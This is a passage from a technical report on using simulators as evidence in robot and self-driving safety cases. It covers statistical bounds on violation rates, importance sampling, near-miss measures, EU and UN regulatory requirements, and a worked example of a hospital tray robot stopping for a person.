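A single violation also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One violation in 299 rollouts is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate from about 0.01% to 1.9%. To estimate a rate of 1% with a standard error of a fifth of its value, the developer needs about 2,500 rollouts. Estimating the rate of fatal crashes takes an impractical amount of testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a self-driving car would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of testing to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers.

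Simulation can't get round this limit without further assumptions. If one robot never commits a violation, and another is identical except that a random 1% of its physical rollouts contain a violation the simulator doesn't model, their simulated results are the same. In 100 physical rollouts, there is a 37% chance that the second robot also shows no violation, and then no statistical method can tell the two apart. Chen and Weng's interval has the same limit, and requires 299 rollouts without a violation to rule out a rate of 1%, even with the best possible stakes.

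#### Intervals that are too narrow

The usual normal-approximation interval can hide this limit. Suppose 30 matched trials contain no violations in simulation or on the robot, and 10,000 additional simulated rollouts contain 20. Every difference between the matched outcomes is zero, so the estimated variance of those differences is also zero. The estimated violation rate is 0.2%, with an interval from about 0.11% to 0.29%. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the random error of the simulation. The 30 physical rollouts are compatible with a violation rate of up to 9.5%.

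If the robot's true rate were 1%, about 70% of such experiments would have no violations in the matched trials and so give an equally misleading interval. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose what to measure, also reports intervals that miss the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events.

Exact bounds avoid the problem because they come from the probability of the observed counts, not from an estimated variance. They assume only that the rollouts are independent and represent the intended use. A developer can also combine them with simulation. Every real violation either occurs in the matched simulated rollout as well or is a missed failure, so

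$$V_r \le V_s + P(\text{missed failure}).$$

Suppose 300 matched trials contain 12 physical violations, all of which the simulator predicted, and 4% of 10,000 simulated rollouts contain a violation. Allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of error, the simulated violation rate is at most 4.4% and the rate of missed failures is at most 1.2%. Their sum, 5.6%, is an upper bound on the physical violation rate. The physical trials alone give a bound of about 6.4%. Using the simulator therefore saves some physical testing, but more simulation can't lower the bound below the 1.2% for missed failures.

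#### Testing hazardous conditions more often

A developer can also see more violations by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then giving each result less weight. If a condition makes up a share $p$ of rollouts in service and a share $q$ of the tests, each result under that condition gets the weight $p/q$. The estimated violation rate is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,y_i.$$

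This is importance sampling. Suppose 5% of the canteen's layouts are crowded, with a glass right next to a plate, and the developer uses such layouts for 100 of 200 physical rollouts. Each result from a crowded layout then has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each result from an ordinary layout has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With 18 violations in the crowded layouts and none in the ordinary ones, the estimated overall violation rate is 0.1 × 18/200 = 0.9%. If the true rates are 18% in crowded layouts and 0.1% in ordinary ones, these 200 rollouts estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 775 rollouts in randomly chosen layouts.

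The method also assumes that the developer knows how often each condition occurs. If crowded layouts make up 10% of service instead of 5%, the estimate should be 1.8%, not 0.9%. It also works well only if the developer has correctly identified the hazardous conditions. A single violation among the 100 rollouts in ordinary layouts would add 0.95 percentage points, roughly doubling the estimate. Even 100 such rollouts without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 3% in those layouts, so the overall rate could be well above 0.9%.

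A simulator can help choose which conditions to test more often. A poor choice makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the weights are correct and every condition has some chance of selection. Layouts that are too dangerous to stage have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a prediction model in a similar way to decide which cases to measure, and reports that this cut the number of measurements by over 80% in some experiments, though not on robots.

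According to *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026), control variates are attractive when the low-fidelity model is accurate across all conditions, and reweighting (importance sampling) is attractive when failures are concentrated in a small region. A simulator that correctly predicts that crowded tables are dangerous, but not which rollouts will fail, is therefore better suited to choosing tests than to correcting their average result.

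#### Measuring how close the robot came

Every rollout has a closest distance between the arm and the diner, even if they never touch. Suppose this distance is normally distributed, with an average of 20 centimetres and a standard deviation of 8.6 centimetres, so that the arm makes contact in 1% of rollouts. A developer who estimates the average and standard deviation from 30 rollouts, then calculates the share of the curve below zero, will typically get a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 5%. That upper limit is lower than the 9.5% the developer would get from counting contacts in 30 rollouts and finding none.

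The gain depends on the assumption that clearances near zero follow the same curve as the observed ones. If the arm usually keeps its distance but the camera fails to detect the diner's hand in one rollout out of 100, the other 99 clearances contain no sign of the danger. Thirty rollouts will usually not include such a failure, and the fitted curve will then not reflect it.

Measuring closest distance can also make a simulator look more useful for estimating rare collisions than it is. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* notes that control variates need a high correlation for the specific quantity being estimated. Luo and colleagues' correlation of 0.995 for closest distance therefore does not show that simulation would save as many physical trials when estimating the share of drives that come within half a metre of another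 car. For that estimate, the developer should record whether the real and simulated drives in each matched trial came within half a metre, then calculate the correlation between those yes-or-no results.

Near misses are a compromise because they happen more often than collisions but still mark dangerous runs. A worked example in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. The simulator fails the accuracy test, so its developers improve it and eventually run 50,000 simulated scenarios, which give a near-miss rate of 2.83% with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. That error measures the uncertainty in the simulated rate, while the rate from the 500 road scenarios has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Turning a near-miss rate into a collision rate also requires knowing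 what share of near misses become collisions, and estimating that share may take many physical collisions.

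## What a safety case can claim from a simulator

A violation rate, correlation or error bound supports a safety case only once the developer ties it to a specific claim. "We validated the simulator" is too broad a claim, because a simulator can predict success well but violations badly, as Peng and colleagues' simulator did.

A usable claim specifies the behaviour, the conditions, the policy version, the measure of agreement between simulation and hardware, the threshold for acceptable agreement, and the physical runs behind it. Leaving one of these out usually makes the claim look broader than its evidence. Without a policy version, people may keep citing the claim after the developer has retrained the policy. Without a threshold set before the trials, almost any result can pass as good agreement. If the physical runs are left out, readers may not realise that only five of "1,000 tests"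 were run on hardware.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

| Claim | Evidence from the simulator | Evidence from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| This hazard can occur | One rollout in which it occurs | One run that reproduces it |
| Policy A is safer than policy B | A lower violation rate for A | Enough runs of similar policies to show that the simulator ranks them correctly by this violation |
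| The violation rate is below a limit | Optional: a simulated rate corrected by matched trials | Enough runs under representative conditions to support the limit |

For self-driving vehicles, Siemens, which sells simulation software, also lists finding difficult scenarios to test physically as a separate objective from gaining statistical confidence in the safety of the whole system.

Showing that a hazard can occur takes little evidence because it doesn't require estimating how often the hazard occurs. Such a finding justifies a redesign or a physical test. But a search that finds no hazard doesn't show that the hazard can't occur. In Miller and colleagues' simulator, the wheelchair could not tip, so no search would have found a policy that tips it.

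Comparing two policies in a simulator can show that one is acceptable only if the other already has a record in service. Suppose policy B has struck three diners in 100,000 runs in the canteen, so that its true rate is below about 8 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. If policy A is safer than B under the same conditions, as the simulator predicts, A's rate is below that limit too. This argument depends on the simulator ranking the two policies correctly, because B's record places no upper limit on the rate of a less safe policy.

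Yang and colleagues suggest using the simulated result to estimate the probability that a policy's real success rate exceeds a threshold. They had not yet tested the idea. For violations, let $\theta$ be the highest acceptable rate and let "pass" mean that the policy met a set standard in simulation. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(V_r < \theta \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid V_r < \theta)\,P(V_r < \theta)}{P(\text{pass})}.$$

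Suppose half of a developer's candidate policies are acceptable on hardware, and the simulator passes 90% of the acceptable ones and 30% of the unacceptable ones. A policy that passes then has a 75% chance of being acceptable. If the simulator also passes 90% of the unacceptable ones, the chance stays at 50%, and the pass carries no information. To know which case applies, the developer needs simulated results for policies that proved unacceptable on hardware, which it won't have if it tests only its best policies there.

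### What regulators and standards require

Regulators of self-driving vehicles have written detailed rules for simulation evidence. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III covers the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and the software around it. Its provisions match most parts of a well-formed claim:

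| Part of the claim | What the EU regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | A clear description of the test objective |
| Conditions | A list of validation scenarios and the limits of their parameters |
| Version | Storage of every simulator version used for certification, with data traceable to it |
| Measure of agreement | Metrics chosen during the analysis of the simulator, such as detection rate, speed or the start of braking |
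| Threshold | A tolerance that the manufacturer justifies for the test objective |
| Physical runs | Documentation of the validation data, with no minimum number of runs |

The regulation requires the manufacturer to justify the tolerance for the test objective. An assessor therefore has grounds to ask why close agreement on lane position should support a claim about stopping for pedestrians, even though the regulation does not require a separate agreement figure for each safety quantity. The manufacturer also has to add safety margins that depend on the uncertainty of the simulated results.

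The manufacturer is allowed to validate parts of the simulator separately, such as the camera model and the braking model. This is a weakness because each part can be accurate on average while the combination still predicts the wrong moment of braking. Another provision may be impossible to meet in full. The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way outside them, but in Peng and colleagues' Clutter tasks, recolouring or moving a few objects broke the agreement on violations.

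The EU rules also provide a later check on the prediction. Each year, the manufacturer must report on safety in service and show no inconsistencies with the performance assessed before the vehicle went on sale. An amendment published on EUR-Lex changed another part of the same annex, so developers need to work from the current text.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The regulations require manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools meet credibility criteria. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a global technical regulation also serves countries with other systems, such as the United States. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical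 Regulation* (2026) that each signatory decides whether to adopt all or part of the technical regulation, so it does not bind American manufacturers directly.

The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft required manufacturers to document a simulator's assumptions, limitations and numerical errors, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft set no fidelity requirement or accuracy threshold. London, who works for a simulator company, attributes this to the difficulty of comparing simulators.

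Regulation 185 also requires assessors to judge whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough conditions to support the claims in the safety case. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the testing-software vendor Foretellix, takes this to mean that one type of test can cover conditions that another misses. Simulation can do this only if the developer has validated the simulator for the conditions the other tests missed. For example, ten thousand simulated drives in rain add little support if the developer has compared the simulator with physical tests only on dry roads.

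Foretellix says Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027, but UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. January 2027 is more plausible for Regulation 185, because countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a May 2026 workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules listed safety margins and credibility levels among the matters that still needed agreement.

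UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer. A developer who relies on simulation has to argue that it is credible for that purpose, but the standard doesn't prescribe how closely the simulation must agree with reality. NASA-STD-7009, the space agency's standard for models and simulations, comes closer to validating each quantity separately. Its 2008 edition graded validation from 0 to 4. Agreement on simplified problems ranked below agreement with experiments on the problem of interest, and agreement with data from the real system in operation ranked highest. The grades apply to the results used for a decision, so a simulator's predictions of position and force could receive different grades.

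Robots other than road vehicles seem to have no equivalent of the EU's credibility assessment. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, so it excludes a robot that delivers trays in a hospital, even if that robot runs similar software. The main safety standards for industrial robots (ISO 10218) and personal care robots (ISO 13482) focus on risk assessment, protective measures and checks on the actual machine. ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that balance actively, including humanoids, was still a draft in 2025. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires some documentation of how manufacturers test and validate autonomous machinery, but it doesn't set out how to judge a simulator. Robot developers can still use the vehicle rules as a template.

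### A robot that must stop for a person

Suppose a wheeled robot carries trays along a hospital corridor at up to 1.2 metres per second. The hazard is that it hits someone who steps out of a doorway. The developer measures the gap between the robot and the person after the robot stops, and counts anything under 10 centimetres as a violation. Before any physical run, the developer decides to reject the simulator if it overestimates the gap by more than 20 centimetres in any run.

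The matched tests use a dummy on a motorised platform. The developer draws 299 encounters at random from the intended conditions, which are a dry floor, normal lighting and a person who appears at least 1.2 metres ahead. The developer runs each encounter once in simulation and once in the corridor. At two minutes each, the physical runs take about ten hours.

At top speed, with the person 1.2 metres ahead, the average distances might be:

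| | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before braking | 24 cm | 30 cm |
| Travel while braking | 33 cm | 36 cm |
| Remaining gap | 63 cm | 54 cm |

Suppose the robot commits no violation in the 299 runs, and the simulator overstates the gap by at most 16 centimetres. The developer can then make this claim:

> Policy release 7, on this robot with its current tyres and brakes, stops at least 10 centimetres from an adult in at least 99% of encounters under the stated conditions, with 95% confidence. The evidence is 299 physical runs without a violation. In those runs, simulator release 14 overstated the gap between the robot and the adult by at most 16 centimetres, within the preset limit of 20.

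The 99% comes from the physical runs alone. The developer can also use the simulator to check particular encounters. If the simulated gap is at least 26 centimetres, the real gap should be at least 10, except in the at most 1% of encounters where the simulator's error may exceed 16 centimetres. The developer can simulate hundreds of doorway positions within the tested conditions, then physically run the ones with the smallest simulated gaps.

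The claim alone does not justify putting the robot in the corridor. If the robot meets 200 people a day, a 1% violation rate means two violations a day. The robot also needs protection that does not depend on the policy, such as a laser scanner that triggers the brakes when something is too close. If the scanner fails in 1% of the encounters that the policy gets wrong, the combined rate is one in 10,000, or one violation every 50 days. The developer would need separate tests to support the scanner's failure rate. Whether the combined rate is acceptable depends on how hard the robot hits.

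#### After retraining

If the developer retrains the policy, the 299 runs no longer establish its violation rate, but some of the evidence can still be used. Braking distance depends mainly on the robot's speed, load and brakes, and on the floor, so the braking measurements still apply if the new policy gives the same stop command within the same range of speeds.

How far the robot travels before braking depends on how quickly the policy recognises a person. If the new network takes a quarter of a second longer with real camera images, the robot travels another 30 centimetres and the average gap shrinks from 54 centimetres to 24. The simulator may not show this delay, because its images are cleaner. As a quick check, the developer can feed the recorded images from the 299 runs to the new network and note when it would have braked. The EU regulation calls this open-loop testing, since the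 recording doesn't respond to the policy's actions. The test is valid only up to the point where the new policy would have driven differently from the old one.

The developer then needs new physical runs to make a new claim about the rate. With 59 runs and no violation, the developer can claim that the retrained policy stops in time in at least 95% of encounters. Claiming the original 99% again takes another 240 runs without a violation.

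If the robot and policy are unchanged, the developer can check a new release of the simulator without new physical runs, by rerunning the 299 encounters in it and comparing the results with the recorded physical runs. If the developer used those recordings to tune the new release, the comparison needs new physical runs.

#### On a wet floor

If water on the floor halves the robot's deceleration from 2 to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 72 centimetres to brake instead of 36, and the average gap falls to 18 centimetres. A simulator that still models a dry floor predicts a gap of 63 centimetres, so the encounter passes the 26-centimetre check. The simulator's error is 45 centimetres, almost three times the largest error in the matched tests. If the deceleration falls to 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot reaches the person.

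The scanner can't be relied on here either, because it uses the same brakes as the policy. The combined rate of one in 10,000 assumed that the scanner would catch 99% of the policy's mistakes, but on a wet floor both can fail for the same reason.

The simplest solution is to exclude wet floors from the claim and make sure the robot doesn't run on them, for instance by having cleaners switch it off before they mop. Otherwise the developer has to measure braking on the wet floor, correct the friction in the simulator and run new matched trials. Those trials should test recognition of a person as well as braking, because reflections from the water may delay recognition. Halving the speed to 0.6 metres per second would let the robot stop in 33 centimetres at the lower deceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

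### Whether validating each behaviour is worth the cost

Testing on the robot alone might take no more work than using a simulator if the developer has to validate the simulator separately for stopping, dropping, spilling and excessive force. In the stopping example, the 299 physical runs established the violation rate without the simulator, and the retrained policy needed 299 more.

For a single policy and a single claim about a rate, the objection is often right, unless simulated and physical violations coincide closely enough to reduce the number of physical runs needed. But that number doesn't have to rise in proportion to the number of behaviours, because one physical run can provide data on several of them. Suppose a developer wants error bounds for five quantities, each covering 95% of runs, with 95% confidence that all five hold. It is enough to have 99% confidence in each bound,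 which takes 90 matched pairs, whereas five separate sets of 59 would take 295. The saving depends on every run exercising all five behaviours, and a run in which nobody steps into the corridor, for example, provides no data on stopping.

The objection also applies much less to weaker claims. If a hazard occurs in one encounter out of 200, finding it takes about 200 random physical runs on average. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, five of the eight runs that repeated simulated failures were unsafe. At that rate, confirming a hazard found in simulation takes about two physical runs. A false alarm wastes a little track time. A hazard that the simulator misses leaves the developer no worse off than without simulation, as long as nobody treats a lack of simulated failures as evidence of safety.

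A claim that the simulator ranks policies correctly is harder to defend because, when violations are rare, checking it can take hundreds of physical runs for each policy. Developers can reduce the number of runs by ranking policies on a measured quantity, such as the average gap after stopping, although a policy with a good average can still have dangerous exceptions more often than another policy.

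Even an unproven ranking can save work if the developer uses it only to choose what to test next. A developer with 20 candidate policies could run all of them in simulation and take the highest-ranked one to the corridor for 299 runs. If that policy is bad, the physical runs will probably reveal it, and the developer will have lost ten hours. If it passes, the claim about its violation rate depends on those runs, not on whether the ranking was right.
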